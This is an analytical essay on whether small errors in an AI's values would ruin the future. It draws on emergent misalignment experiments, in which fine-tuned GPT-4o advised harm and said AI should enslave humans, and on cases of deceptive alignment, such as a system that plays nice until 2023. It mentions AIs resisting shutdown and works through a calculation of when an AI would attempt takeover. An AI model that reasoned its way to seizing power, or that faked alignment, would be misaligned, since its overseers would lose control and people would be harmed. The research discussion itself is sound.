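Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in many unrelated ways, help show whether different values fail separately or together. Reward models reveal little about this because they reduce quality to one number. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the model did not disclose to the user. The trained model also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, for example by giving malicious advice and claiming that AI should enslave humans.

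The rate of misaligned answers varied widely between models. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it was about 20% for the retrained GPT-4o and zero for the original GPT-4o. It was about 5% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and the same group later measured a rate of roughly 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues replicated the effect with other harmful training data, including bad medical advice. They obtained rates of up to 40% and found the effect even in a model with half a billion parameters.

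Betley and his colleagues also trained models on the same kind of code in conversations where the user asked for insecure examples for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. This prevented the broad misalignment, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. A common explanation for the misalignment is that the model had learned from human writing what sort of character would secretly sabotage a user's program, and that training moved it towards that character as a whole.

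If that explanation is right, a model's values tend to fail together, as in the earlier example where training missed either all 20 essential components or none. Training would then be unlikely to produce a mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition. A model that wants to enslave people has more than a small error in its values, so its behaviour is little evidence of how much damage a small error would do.

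These rates do not show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers chose harmful training data and selected the questions. The experiments also sample answers instead of maximising a goal. It is hard to attribute a single stable goal to a model that gives misaligned answers only 20% of the time. The model may be moving between several characters, and the percentage does not show which of them would prevail if it had far more power and time to reflect.

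To estimate how often training goes wrong, researchers also need to count the times it goes right. Carlsmith complains that people treat the strange behaviour of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not treat the scarcity of similar incidents as evidence that it is easy. He also observed in 2025 that when AI systems deceived people or resisted being shut down, they mostly did so for reasons that people could recognise, such as completing a task or remaining helpful. He had not yet seen especially worrying cases of a system pursuing a truly alien goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

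A system that cares too much about finishing its task still has all its motives but gives one of them too much weight. This is some evidence for Grace's view that the errors in trained systems are smaller than deletions. But observers can recognise a motive only if it affects behaviour in situations they have seen, so this evidence leaves out errors that would appear only under extreme optimisation.

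### Goals that were never close

All of this evidence depends on a system's behaviour revealing something about its goal. Grace concedes that training might accidentally create a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goal until it is free to pursue its own. Because its behaviour would already look right, training would not keep its real goal near the target, and she says the goal could be almost anything. The goal may then be nowhere near human values, in which case the question of what small errors do would not arise.

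Grace discussed this possibility in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, a 2021 interview for Filan's podcast. She distinguished a system that misses the mark a little, like a face generator that occasionally produces a strange face, from one that misses it by a lot while appearing to hit it. Filan suggested an example of a goal that would pass every test: play nice until it is definitely 2023, then go wild. He noted that researchers had not seen the most worrying versions of the problem. Grace replied that a machine pretending to be something it isn't would naturally be hard to detect.

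For a system like this, a sample of good answers measures how well it pretends. Carlsmith therefore treats ruling out deliberate deception as a separate step, needed before we can trust tests of how a system's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

Even for honest systems, the experiments are limited by the number of options they cover. Choosing among 8,192 answers is weak optimisation even for ordinary text. If a language model builds an answer from 100 word fragments, with 50,000 to choose from at each step, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers, most of them gibberish. A superintelligence would choose among plans for the physical world, and no experiment has yet optimised a learned goal over anything like that range.

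## Differences between people and between moral theories

Nobody has optimised a person's values over that range of options either. But people know something about how their values differ, and they can ask what they would think of one another's ideal futures. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith uses this question to test how far the fragility thesis extends. Each person's values differ slightly from everyone else's. If almost every small difference lost almost all value, your neighbour's ideal future would be nearly worthless by your standards, and vice versa.

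The test is to imagine what would happen if your neighbour became superintelligent, settled on a consistent set of goals and rearranged every reachable galaxy to suit them. Getting on well with your neighbour now is weak evidence that the result would be good. As Carlsmith points out, people coexist partly because laws, incentives and other people's power stop any one person from rearranging everything to suit their own goals.

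### Ideal futures that other people would reject

Carlsmith's clearest case is the disagreement between classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Members of the two groups often think alike and read the same blogs, and both would cure a painful disease. With unlimited power, however, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss. Negative utilitarians would prefer an empty universe because nobody would suffer in it, but by classical standards that universe would have no value.

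Negative and classical utilitarians really do disagree, but the difference between them isn't subtle. Negative utilitarians give happiness no weight, so by classical standards their goal has a value deleted from it. Grace already accepts that such deletions can destroy almost all value.

A smaller difference in values could divide the classical utilitarians themselves. Suppose they all want to turn matter into hedonium, a hypothetical substance that produces the most pleasure possible, but after reflection they settle on slightly different ideas of the best pleasure. One group wants hedonium-1 and the other hedonium-2. Carlsmith asks whether each group would see the other as little better than a paperclip maximiser.

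The answer depends on how much hedonium-2 contains of what the first group values. If it contains 95% as much, the first group loses 5%. The first group loses everything if it thinks hedonium-2 involves no real pleasure. Carlsmith raises the possibility but doesn't estimate how likely either result is.

He also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to railway lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then split towards opposite suburbs. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all approve of giving to charity, but their systems diverge when taken to extremes, which is extremal Goodhart applied to human moralities. Alexander suggests that utilitarianism then leads to a universe tiled with rats on heroin, while religious morality leads to people singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

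These examples probably exaggerate how far apart people are. Alexander compares theories, and a theory can leave out things that its supporters still care about. A utilitarian who is horrified by the rats cares about things the simple theory omits, so optimising the theory would already depart from their own values.

### Accepting or denying the result

Someone could accept that most people's ideal futures are nearly worthless to one another. But Carlsmith points out an uncomfortable implication of this reasoning, which is that if any slight difference in values makes a future nearly worthless, you can't trust even your future self, because your values may shift a little when you read a book or fall in love. Only you, exactly as you are now, could safely rule the universe. He says this isn't Yudkowsky's view, but he thinks some of the assumptions behind Yudkowsky's case for AI risk lead in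 this direction.

A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay objected that if adding powerful agents with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, since every new person reduces our share of power. A defender could answer that slightly different values become dangerous only when someone can optimise for them without limit, and population growth gives nobody that ability.

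Accepting the result also changes what is special about AI. An AI system whose values were as close to yours as a stranger's would rule no worse than the stranger by your standards.

Carlsmith leans toward the alternative, which is to deny the result. He thinks a great many people would produce a far better future than one full of paperclips. If he is right about most people, the almost-all reading is false for the kinds of differences in values that separate one person from another. The existential reading could still be true, since it requires only one person with slightly different values whose ideal future would be worthless.

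Carlsmith suggests that a reassuring result for people would also give clues about AI systems. But the differences between people are not a fair sample of the errors that training might produce. People have similar bodies, genes and brains, and they grow up in overlapping cultures. They may therefore share every essential component of value and differ mostly in how much weight they give to each. Their ideal futures could then be good by one another's standards even if deleting any component would destroy almost all value. An AI system might also differ from people in some respect in which all people are alike, and comparing people would reveal nothing about that.

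### Convergence is a separate claim

Defenders of the almost-all reading can also reply that people's values differ now but would become the same, or nearly the same, after enough reflection. In that case, people would not be near misses for one another in the relevant sense, and the test would not count against fragility.

Carlsmith insists that convergence is a separate claim from fragility. Fragility concerns how much value a given difference destroys, while convergence concerns whether any difference remains after reflection. People whose values all ended up the same could produce good futures for one another even if value were extremely fragile. People who kept their differences forever could still lose little if value were robust. So evidence that strangers' ideal futures would be good can't refute the almost-all reading unless some differences between people remain after reflection.

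A defender who relies on convergence needs separate evidence for it, which Carlsmith thinks nobody has supplied. Shared biology makes people more alike than a person and an AI system are likely to be, but nobody has shown that it makes people alike enough. The general argument from extreme optimisation also sets no minimum size for a dangerous difference. If Soares is right that a mind full of competing mechanisms can end up with very different values depending on how it resolves its conflicts, the same may be true of human minds.

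Selfishness is a more ordinary obstacle. Two complete egoists might have the same idea of a good life, but each wants it only for themselves. Most people are less extreme, though many care much more about their own families and communities than about strangers. In a rich enough world, these desires might be satisfied quickly, leaving nearly all resources for more impartial aims. Carlsmith replies that this is another convenient empirical assumption, and that if satiable desires solve the problem for people, engineers might be able to give AI systems satiable goals too.

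### Human values as a region

Grace draws a more hopeful conclusion from the differences between people. If people would still disagree after reflection, human values are a region in the space of possible values, not a single point. A future governed by an AI system whose values fell inside that region would be no worse in expectation than one governed by people other than you. Even one person's values may cover a region, since small accidents in how you reflected could lead you to different conclusions. A slightly misaligned AI system might therefore have exactly the values you would have reached if your reflection had gone differently.

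She also gives a reason to expect AI errors to be about as large as the differences between people. People partly learn their values from examples, as trained systems do, so similar processes may produce both kinds of variation. She thinks the question is how close an AI system's values must be to ours, and that nobody knows the answer.

Her conclusion is limited because she compares an AI system's future with one that other people would choose, and both could be poor by your standards. She adds that an AI system inside the region could still deprive you of a great deal of value if your own ideal future is vastly better than other people's and you lose some small share of the future that you had expected to control. She doesn't think these conditions obviously hold, and she says that if they do, you should worry about more general problems than AI.

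A calculation with invented figures shows how much the first condition matters. Suppose you expected to control 0.1% of all resources and other people to control the rest, but an AI system with values like those people's takes everything.

| Value of resources in other people's hands, relative to yours | Total value before | Total value after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.05% | 50% | 0.1% |
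| 0.001% | 0.101% | 0.001% | 99% |

If other people's ideal futures are half as good as yours by your own values, the change makes little difference to you. If they are almost worthless to you, you lose nearly all the value you could have expected, because it came from your small share. The comparison with other people is therefore comforting only if the differences between people's values don't destroy most of the value, which is the point in dispute.

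### The share of the best feasible future

Whether your neighbour's future counts as nearly worthless also depends on what you compare it with. In *Better Futures* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a future could be wonderful compared with today's world and still fall very far short of what is possible.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) score futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. By "best feasible" they mean a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They score any other future by comparing it to a gamble between these two. If you think a future is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, its score is 0.3. They call a future "mostly great" if it scores more than 0.5 and "near-best", or a eutopia,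 if it scores more than 0.9.

The same gamble makes Carlsmith's test more precise. If your neighbour's ideal future were worth less than 1% of yours, you should prefer a 2% chance of your own ideal future and a 98% chance of human extinction to a guarantee of your neighbour's. Anyone who finds that choice absurd either thinks the neighbour's future is worth much more than 1% of their own or does not value futures in the way these scores require.

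Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future might be several factors multiplied together, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that one flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future. A future full of happy, free clones would then score badly because it lacks diversity. In their toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. Three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, while a future at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible one in this example, is worth about 0.48.

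This model also implies that only about 1.5% of futures reach half the value of the best feasible one, so nearly all of them lose most of the attainable value. But only about 38% lose more than 99% of it. Whether a claim about "almost all" futures is true therefore depends on how large a loss the claim refers to.

Most futures in this model are also far from near misses, because they get several factors badly wrong. Suppose instead that every factor lies between 0.9 and 1. With five factors, the product is at least 0.59, so every future keeps more than half the value of a perfect one. With 100 such factors, the average future is worth about 0.6% of a perfect one, and roughly 97% of futures lose more than 99% of the value. Small errors in every factor therefore destroy almost all value only if there are many factors. These factors directly determine the outcome's value, unlike the weights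 in the earlier product model, where an agent with slightly wrong weights still spent nearly the right amount on everything.

### Fussy and easygoing moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best by its standards, and "easygoing" if a wide range does. As a rough cut-off, a view is fussy if the probability of a mostly great future is below 1%, assuming humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. This is a claim about almost all futures, weighted by probability, but it differs from the almost-all reading of fragility in two ways. It concerns losing half the attainable value instead of 99%, and it covers every future in which humanity survives, including those that slightly wrong goals would never produce.

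Many people's views sound easygoing at first. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people live happily, free to do almost anything that harms nobody else, while science advances and nature recovers. They argue that its inhabitants could still be making a serious moral mistake without noticing, even though their world seems close to the best possible.

Several of the possible mistakes they list look small. Philosophers disagree, for instance, about whether a good life consists of pleasant experiences, satisfied preferences or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today much the same things are good under all three theories, including health, education and money. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of mind might have to choose between machines that feel nothing but bliss and people who lead rich, difficult lives. Either choice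 could, by some theories, waste almost all the value that was possible.

Discounting the future is another possible mistake. Suppose one person cares equally about welfare in every year, while another cares 2% less for each year of delay. They agree about nearly every choice whose effects arrive within a year. But the second person gives welfare a thousand years from now about one 600-millionth of the weight of welfare today, and would sacrifice enormous benefits then for trivial ones now. This is a reweighting, since both people value the same things, and whether it counts as small depends on whether it is measured over a year or a millennium.

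Moorhouse and MacAskill then argue that fussiness is hard to avoid whichever moral view is correct. They begin with views on which value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. The reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. They think using every galaxy would not be enough either, because the best uses of matter are probably far more valuable than almost all others. If the best use is a computer the size of a sugar cube that runs a brief experience of bliss, a universe full of ordinary happy people falls far short.

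The evidence for that last step is thin. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, but they suspect him of exaggerating. They also cite a survey where more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. A factor of two is far less than the factor of 100 that would make the second-best use of matter a near-total loss.

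Other views put an upper limit on value. If the limit applies to the whole universe, the value humanity adds may still be proportional to the resources it uses, because a vast universe probably contains many other civilisations and humanity would add only a small fraction of the total. Such a view is therefore easygoing only if it limits the difference that humanity itself makes, and if that limit is low enough for us to get near it.

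Even then, much depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose it applies a separate limit to each, treats them symmetrically, and adds the results. Suppose also that a utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the limit on good. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a civilisation that spans all 10²² stars of the reachable universe, in which one part in 10²² is bad. The bad parts add up to one star system's worth, which gets at least halfway to the limit on bad. This almost flawless civilisation therefore scores at most about half the best possible total.

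A view that subtracts bad things from good ones before applying the limit escapes this problem and is probably easygoing. But Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible for other reasons. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out the good things in other galaxies, adding one happy planetary system would raise the whole future from the value of extinction to mostly great. They also think the view could favour human extinction, because a small risk of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of an excellent one.

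Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. That conclusion rests on judgements about which implications are too strange to accept, and fussy views have strange implications too. If a view sets no upper limit on value, it implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They acknowledge this. They also leave out views that can't rank every pair of futures, and concede that most people's preferences today may not be representable on a single numerical scale.

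### One departure, several verdicts

Which departures count as catastrophic, and so what share of them do, depends on the moral view. The table uses three of these views to score three outcomes that slightly wrong goals might produce. The figures are illustrative and assume that n stars' worth of good things gets 1 − 2⁻ⁿ of the way to the limit, and that bad things count equally in the other direction.

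| Outcome | No limit on value | Separate limits on good and bad | One limit, after subtracting bad from good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect society around one star, nothing elsewhere | Under 0.001% | 50% | 50% |
| A perfect society around every star except seven, which contain only misery | Almost 100% | 0.8% | Almost 100% |
| Every star settled, but with 0.5% of the best possible value per star | 0.5% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

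If each outcome is equally likely, two thirds of departures lose more than 99% of the value under the view without a limit, one third do under the view with separate limits, and none do under the remaining view. The agent's goal and the resulting future are the same in each row, so the disagreement comes entirely from the standard used to judge them. Even someone who knew exactly what training produces couldn't say what share of small errors are catastrophic without choosing among these views.

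The society around one star could be a common-sense utopia. In one example, Moorhouse and MacAskill give such a utopia a score of 0.0001 on an unlimited view and 0.8 on views with a limit. The first score is well below the 1% threshold, even though billions of people would live there happily, without war or needless suffering. If an AI system with slightly wrong values produced this future, it would have destroyed almost all value on the unlimited view while fulfilling most people's hopes.

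### Aiming at a narrow target

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a companion essay also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that we are not almost certain to miss a near-best future just because the range of such futures is narrow. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers try to build them. Similarly, only a tiny fraction of possible genomes produce working wings, but natural selection produced flying animals more than once.

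A narrow target is therefore hard to hit only if nothing steers towards it. Moorhouse and MacAskill define fussiness under roughly this condition, since they assume no more deliberate effort than people make today. Steering also matters for the almost-all reading, because engineers who train an AI system on human judgements are steering towards human values. But steering helps only with errors that somebody can detect. Aircraft designers learn from crashes, but people in a mediocre future might see nothing wrong with it.

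Many readers of Moorhouse and MacAskill's early drafts thought that even a global dictator would probably work out what makes the future valuable, come to care about it and mostly succeed in achieving it. Moorhouse and MacAskill are much less confident. They say that people agree today partly because goods such as health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, and partly because disagreeing openly puts people at a disadvantage. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their views have had little chance to diverge. Similarly, two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres must still be close together, but after 100 miles they may be far apart. If reflection works like a random walk, the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of the time they spend reflecting, so four times as much reflection doubles it.

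In Forethought's more detailed version of the hedonium case, two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are the most pleasant and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Forethought thinks they would be extremely unlikely to agree if there are no objective facts about value. If there are such facts, people are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but they may not want to act on those beliefs.

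Some commenters objected that, after reflection, they would still want other people, especially people like themselves, to get what they want. Other people's ideal futures would then be valuable to them even without convergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that reflection could change everyone so much that this hope resembles a six-year-old's belief that a classmate will be a best friend forever. This casts doubt on the objection but doesn't refute it, because some childhood friendships last and a general wish for others to be satisfied doesn't depend on their staying the same.

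Greater wealth might also make people more generous, because selfish desires are easier to satisfy than the desire to do good, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Forethought estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing it, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that.

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three possibilities about convergence under good conditions: almost nobody converges, people converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems, or a large share of all three groups converges. They find the second possibility less plausible than many people do. If the target is very narrow, shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to it, so something outside human nature, such as unusually strong arguments for the correct view, would have to lead them there. Those arguments might persuade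 AI systems too. But only under the second possibility are people safe for one another while a slightly different AI system is not, so anyone who answers Carlsmith's test by appealing to convergence needs a reason to expect it among humans but not between humans and AI systems.

People who never agree might still trade. A majority could build a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to a minority with grander ambitions, and both would get nearly everything they want. But people with similar values may gain less from trade than people with very different ones. Two people who both care most about worship, but of different gods, want the same resources for incompatible purposes, while either could easily strike a deal with an environmentalist.

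MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. But an average does not show how often almost all value is lost. An average of 7% could mean that 7% of futures are perfect and the rest are worthless, or that every future achieves 7% of its possible value and none reaches the 99% threshold for loss.

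## Which reading the arguments for AI catastrophe need

How often small errors in an AI's values would ruin the future matters much more for some arguments about AI than for others. Anyone who predicts that a nearly aligned superintelligence will ruin the future has to show that most of the errors it is likely to have would do so. Showing that some errors would may be enough to argue that developers should check an AI system's goals before releasing it.

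### Predicting a ruined future

The standard argument, as Grace reconstructs it, has three steps. Superhuman AI systems will probably have goals. The outcomes they want will probably be about as bad as an empty universe. And since these systems will be able to take control from people, whether suddenly or gradually, the future will very likely be bad. Fragility supports the second step by answering the objection that developers will aim for human values and get close.

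Part of the argument does not depend on fragility. Most goals give a powerful agent a reason to want more resources, which brings it into conflict with everyone else. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but if energy is scarce, each has a reason to take the other's share. This explains why an AI system might fight people for control, but it doesn't show that the system would create a worthless world if it won.

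The better developers aim, the more the forecast depends on fragility. Suppose that a share s of superintelligences have near-miss goals, that a share f of those goals are fatal, and that every goal further from human values is fatal too. If one of these systems takes control, the chance that it destroys almost all value is

(1 − s) + s × f.

If only 20% of systems have near-miss goals, this chance is at least 80%, even if near misses are harmless. If 90% do, the chance is 10% if no near misses are fatal, 37% if 30% are, and 99% if 99% are. So a pessimist who expects alignment methods to improve needs f to be high, where f is the share of fatal errors among those that training produces. To call catastrophe "very likely", the pessimist might need an f of only 90%, which is slightly weaker than the almost-all reading. The existential reading doesn't imply that f is above zero, because training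 might never produce the fatal errors that exist.

### Guarantees and predictions

Wentworth relied on a weaker premise when he and Shah debated Grace's earlier essay, which Turner assesses in *Review of 'But exactly how complex and fragile?'*. He held that a safety argument is useless if nobody can verify it, because checking that a system is safe is the whole point of AI safety research. He would have accepted reasoning from strong enough prior knowledge in place of mathematical proof, but not a judgement, based on assumptions nobody could check, that an AI system would probably be safe.

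Another participant objected that verification is only one means to the research's goal of saving the world, and asked whether it would matter, if the world survived, that nobody had verified beforehand that it would. Wentworth replied with his comparison to the world's largest bridge. He argued that a simulation leaves little doubt about whether its model fits the bridge, while extrapolating from ordinary bridges to a record-breaking one leaves a lot.

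The existential reading supports his demand, because an AI with a fatal goal could pass every test. But the demand is justified only if nobody can show that such goals are extremely unlikely.

Testing alone is a poor way to show that a disaster is very unlikely. If something has not happened in n independent trials, the usual 95% upper limit on its probability per trial is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a disaster, the chance of one in the next trial could still be 1%, and it takes 30,000 such trials to bring the limit down to one in 10,000. Developers may get only one trial of a superintelligence that has a real opportunity to take over.

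Shah, who was only making a prediction, asked whether Wentworth meant that disaster was nearly certain if researchers failed to verify an AI's goals, and if so, why. Wentworth didn't defend that claim, which would be close to the almost-all reading. He said he had taken Grace to be asking why safety researchers care about fragility, and that he mostly avoids discussions of timelines and priorities. So Shah's and Wentworth's main positions are compatible, since someone can expect an AI system to turn out well and still refuse to release it unchecked.

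### Values that have to be exactly right

Yudkowsky and Soares make a much more confident prediction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As *IABIED Book Review* quotes it, the book's thesis is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques". In a critique written the same year, Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at the AI company Anthropic, says he thinks much of the book assumes an AI's motivations must be exactly right. That assumption sounds like the claim that every small error is fatal, which the thesis doesn't require. The thesis is about the systems that current techniques or similar ones would produce, so it could be true even if most near misses were harmless.

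Yudkowsky also says that the book doesn't rely heavily on his old fragility thesis. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current technology is too poor to produce an AI so close to human values that it cares about love, happiness and novelty but not about music or freedom. He expects an AI that gets some parts of the goal roughly right in training, but whose favourite outcomes elsewhere are very different from what its designers hoped for.

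Such a goal is a near miss if its distance from human values is measured only on the training cases, but it is far off if distance means the largest disagreement about any outcome. Yudkowsky has therefore set aside the deletions in his original essay but kept extremal Goodhart. His new claim is about almost all small errors, since he is describing what current methods would typically produce.

The best case for it starts from how AI systems acquire their motives. Training rewards certain behaviour, and the system ends up with whatever mixture of drives happens to produce it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who had more children but gave people desires for other things, such as sex and calories. Those desires served reproduction well enough until people invented condoms. A superintelligence would have far more new options than people do, and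 Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training.

They add that if an AI has many different preferences, at least one is likely to be open-ended, meaning that the AI can always satisfy it slightly better with more matter and energy. For example, if each of 100 preferences has an independent 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is exceeds 99%. They complete the argument in the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, where they argue that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about us "even a small amount".

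The arguments need that last claim because an AI that cared about people even slightly might keep them alive. An AI that left people one billionth of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would leave them 20. On a moral view that sets no limit on value, the AI would still have destroyed almost all value, but the prediction that everyone dies would be false.

Carlsmith grants that if an AI optimises the long-term future extremely hard for values that aren't exactly right, the result will be roughly worthless, unless the AI also gives some real weight to the right ones. But he questions whether AI systems will have many strange drives, since an AI might instead be fixated on a single odd version of reward. He also points out that one open-ended drive gives an AI a reason to want power, but its other motives may outweigh that drive.

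He finds the comparison with natural selection misleading in one respect. Natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors care about reproductive fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. AI systems learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human writing, so training can at least build on them. His main complaint is that the book mostly shows that an AI's motives won't carry over perfectly to new situations. To predict catastrophe, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that these failures include trying to seize power in situations where the AI could succeed.

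### Near misses that are worse than extinction

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to prevent suffering, worries about near misses even if they are rare. On his site, Reducing Suffering, he argues that an AI whose goal is almost right could do more harm than one that cares only about paperclips. A paperclip maximiser would have no particular reason to create minds, but an AI with nearly human values might create enormous numbers of them and get something wrong. In the notation used earlier, L(V) would then exceed 1, because the outcome would have negative value.

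Tomasik's extreme case is the misplaced minus sign, which makes an AI pursue the worst outcome by human standards. In a somewhat more realistic case, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, and the creatures suffer from severe mental illness. He expects far less suffering per mind in the second case because the AI isn't trying to cause any.

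He also gives an example of an almost correct message that did more harm than a meaningless one would have. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to warn colleagues that an email was illegitimate, but he typed "legitimate". Hackers then got into the campaign chairman's account, which would not have happened if the aide had typed the right word or even gibberish.

Tomasik uses a simple calculation to show that his argument can hold even if a catastrophic error is very unlikely. Suppose that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that an AI could create. Giving an AI the goal of reducing suffering can at best eliminate that millionth. Giving it the goal therefore does more harm than good on average if the chance that a sign error makes it maximise suffering instead is above about one in a million. So the argument works even if 99.9% of near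 misses are harmless. It requires the existential reading, that some small errors destroy almost all value, and a probability of such an error above that threshold.

But the threshold depends on a guess about the default future. If that future contained 1% of the possible suffering, a sign error would have to be 10,000 times as likely before the verdict changed. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and notes that developers could guard against sign errors with checks and independent copies of the goal. He also doubts that near misses are worse overall. A nearly aligned AI might avoid the worst kinds of agony, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate creatures in unbearable pain if that helped it make paperclips.

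He expects the danger of near misses to rise and then fall as alignment research improves, because a near miss requires research good enough to aim AI systems at human values but not good enough to get those values exactly right. More research could therefore increase this risk for a while, though it would also reduce others. An earlier paper on the same concern, *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016), lists near misses alongside uncontrolled AI and controlled AI that goes wrong. It recommends steering away from the worst futures, because avoiding them may be much easier than getting everything right.

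Related arguments about suffering depend less on near misses. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) presents risks of astronomical suffering as comparable to extinction in severity and probability, which is a stronger claim than Tomasik's calculation requires. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that an AI system perfectly aligned with society's present values could lock in their flaws. In that case training would have worked as intended, so the risk would depend on how likely it is that people's present values are mistaken.

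### Why an AI system would take over

So far, the question has been how good or bad a future created by an AI would be by human standards. That is the most direct use of fragility, but Carlsmith distinguishes two others. Fragility might also help explain why an AI would try to take over when success was easy, or why it would try when success was hard.

It adds little to the explanation of easy takeovers. Suppose a future run by people would give an AI 99% of what it wants. If the AI could take over with almost no effort and almost no chance of failure, the remaining 1% would still be a reason to do it. Carlsmith argues that even an AI with perfect long-term values could have such a reason, because it would probably manage the future better than people who reflect poorly and fight among themselves. That takeover might be good for us.

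When success is uncertain, the AI has to consider what it would give up. The following calculation is illustrative. Let T be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, F the value of a failed attempt, and S the value of the best future in which it leaves people in control. An attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than

(S − F) / (T − F).

If T is 1, the AI needs at least these chances of success:

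| Value to the AI of a human-run future (S) | If failure is worth 0 | If failure is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 50.5% |

An AI with a 99.9% chance of success would try to take over in every case in the table. With a 20% chance, it would try only if a human-run future were nearly worthless to it and it had little to fear from failure. Fragility matters here because people with superintelligent help might optimise the future for human values, and an AI with slightly different values might then find that future worthless. People might find the AI's preferred future worthless for the same reason.

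An AI may lose much less if people stay in control than people would lose if the AI took over. Suppose that, in the earlier product model with ten equally important components of value, an AI lacks one of them. It would spend a ninth of its budget on each of the other nine and nothing on the tenth, so its future would be worthless to people. People would spend a tenth on each component, which would give the AI 90% of the most it could achieve. If a failed takeover were worth 0 to the AI, it would need a better than 90% chance of success before it tried.

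The argument about hard takeovers therefore needs its own almost-all claim, that most AI systems would place little value on the futures people are likely to create. Thought experiments about how people would value an AI's future don't establish this. People could also make their future more attractive to AI systems. If an AI could get 99% of what it wanted from a small amount of resources, a credible promise to share that much would give it much less reason to gamble on a takeover. Carlsmith suggests such commitments as a way to reduce conflict whether or not value is fragile.

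### Assumptions about optimisation, time and power

The forecast of catastrophe also assumes that the AI optimises extremely hard. Grace doubts that developers will want such an AI. If a powerful maximiser with a slightly wrong goal tends to cause disasters, weaker ones should cause smaller problems for their owners, who should then prefer less single-minded systems. She imagines a system that tidies a house using a huge number of simple reflexes, with no tendency to look for strange new ways to make the house tidier.

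One reply is that an AI able to rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies and become more like a maximiser. Grace thinks that there is pressure to become consistent, but that nobody knows how strong it is or where it leads. For example, suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it tries to fix this by ranking oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular.

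The smaller the error, the more this assumption matters. An AI that wants paperclips will produce little that people value even if it makes only a moderate effort. Carlsmith contrasts this AI with one whose ideas of being helpful, harmless and honest are slightly wrong. The second AI may behave much like a correctly aligned system until it searches very hard for unusual options, and he considers it an open question how hard it would have to search.

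Goals about the distant future make takeover more attractive, because power takes time to acquire and use. Grace points out that someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in playing better. Carlsmith expects companies to want AI systems that plan over years, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build one that cares about every galaxy for all time. A ten-year goal could still be dangerous, because an AI that could seize power in one year would have nine years left to use it.

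Many people feel that the future would be safer if several AI systems shared power, even if none had exactly the right values. Carlsmith is unsure why it would be, since people gain nothing if a paperclip maximiser divides the universe with AI systems that want staples and thumbtacks.

Sharing power among AI systems protects well against fatal errors if they are rare, but not if they are common. Suppose ten systems each control a tenth of all resources, and their errors are independent. If 30% of errors are fatal, the chance that all ten systems have fatal errors is about six in a million, compared with a 30% chance of disaster if one system controls everything. If 99% of errors are fatal, the chance that all ten have fatal errors is still 90%.

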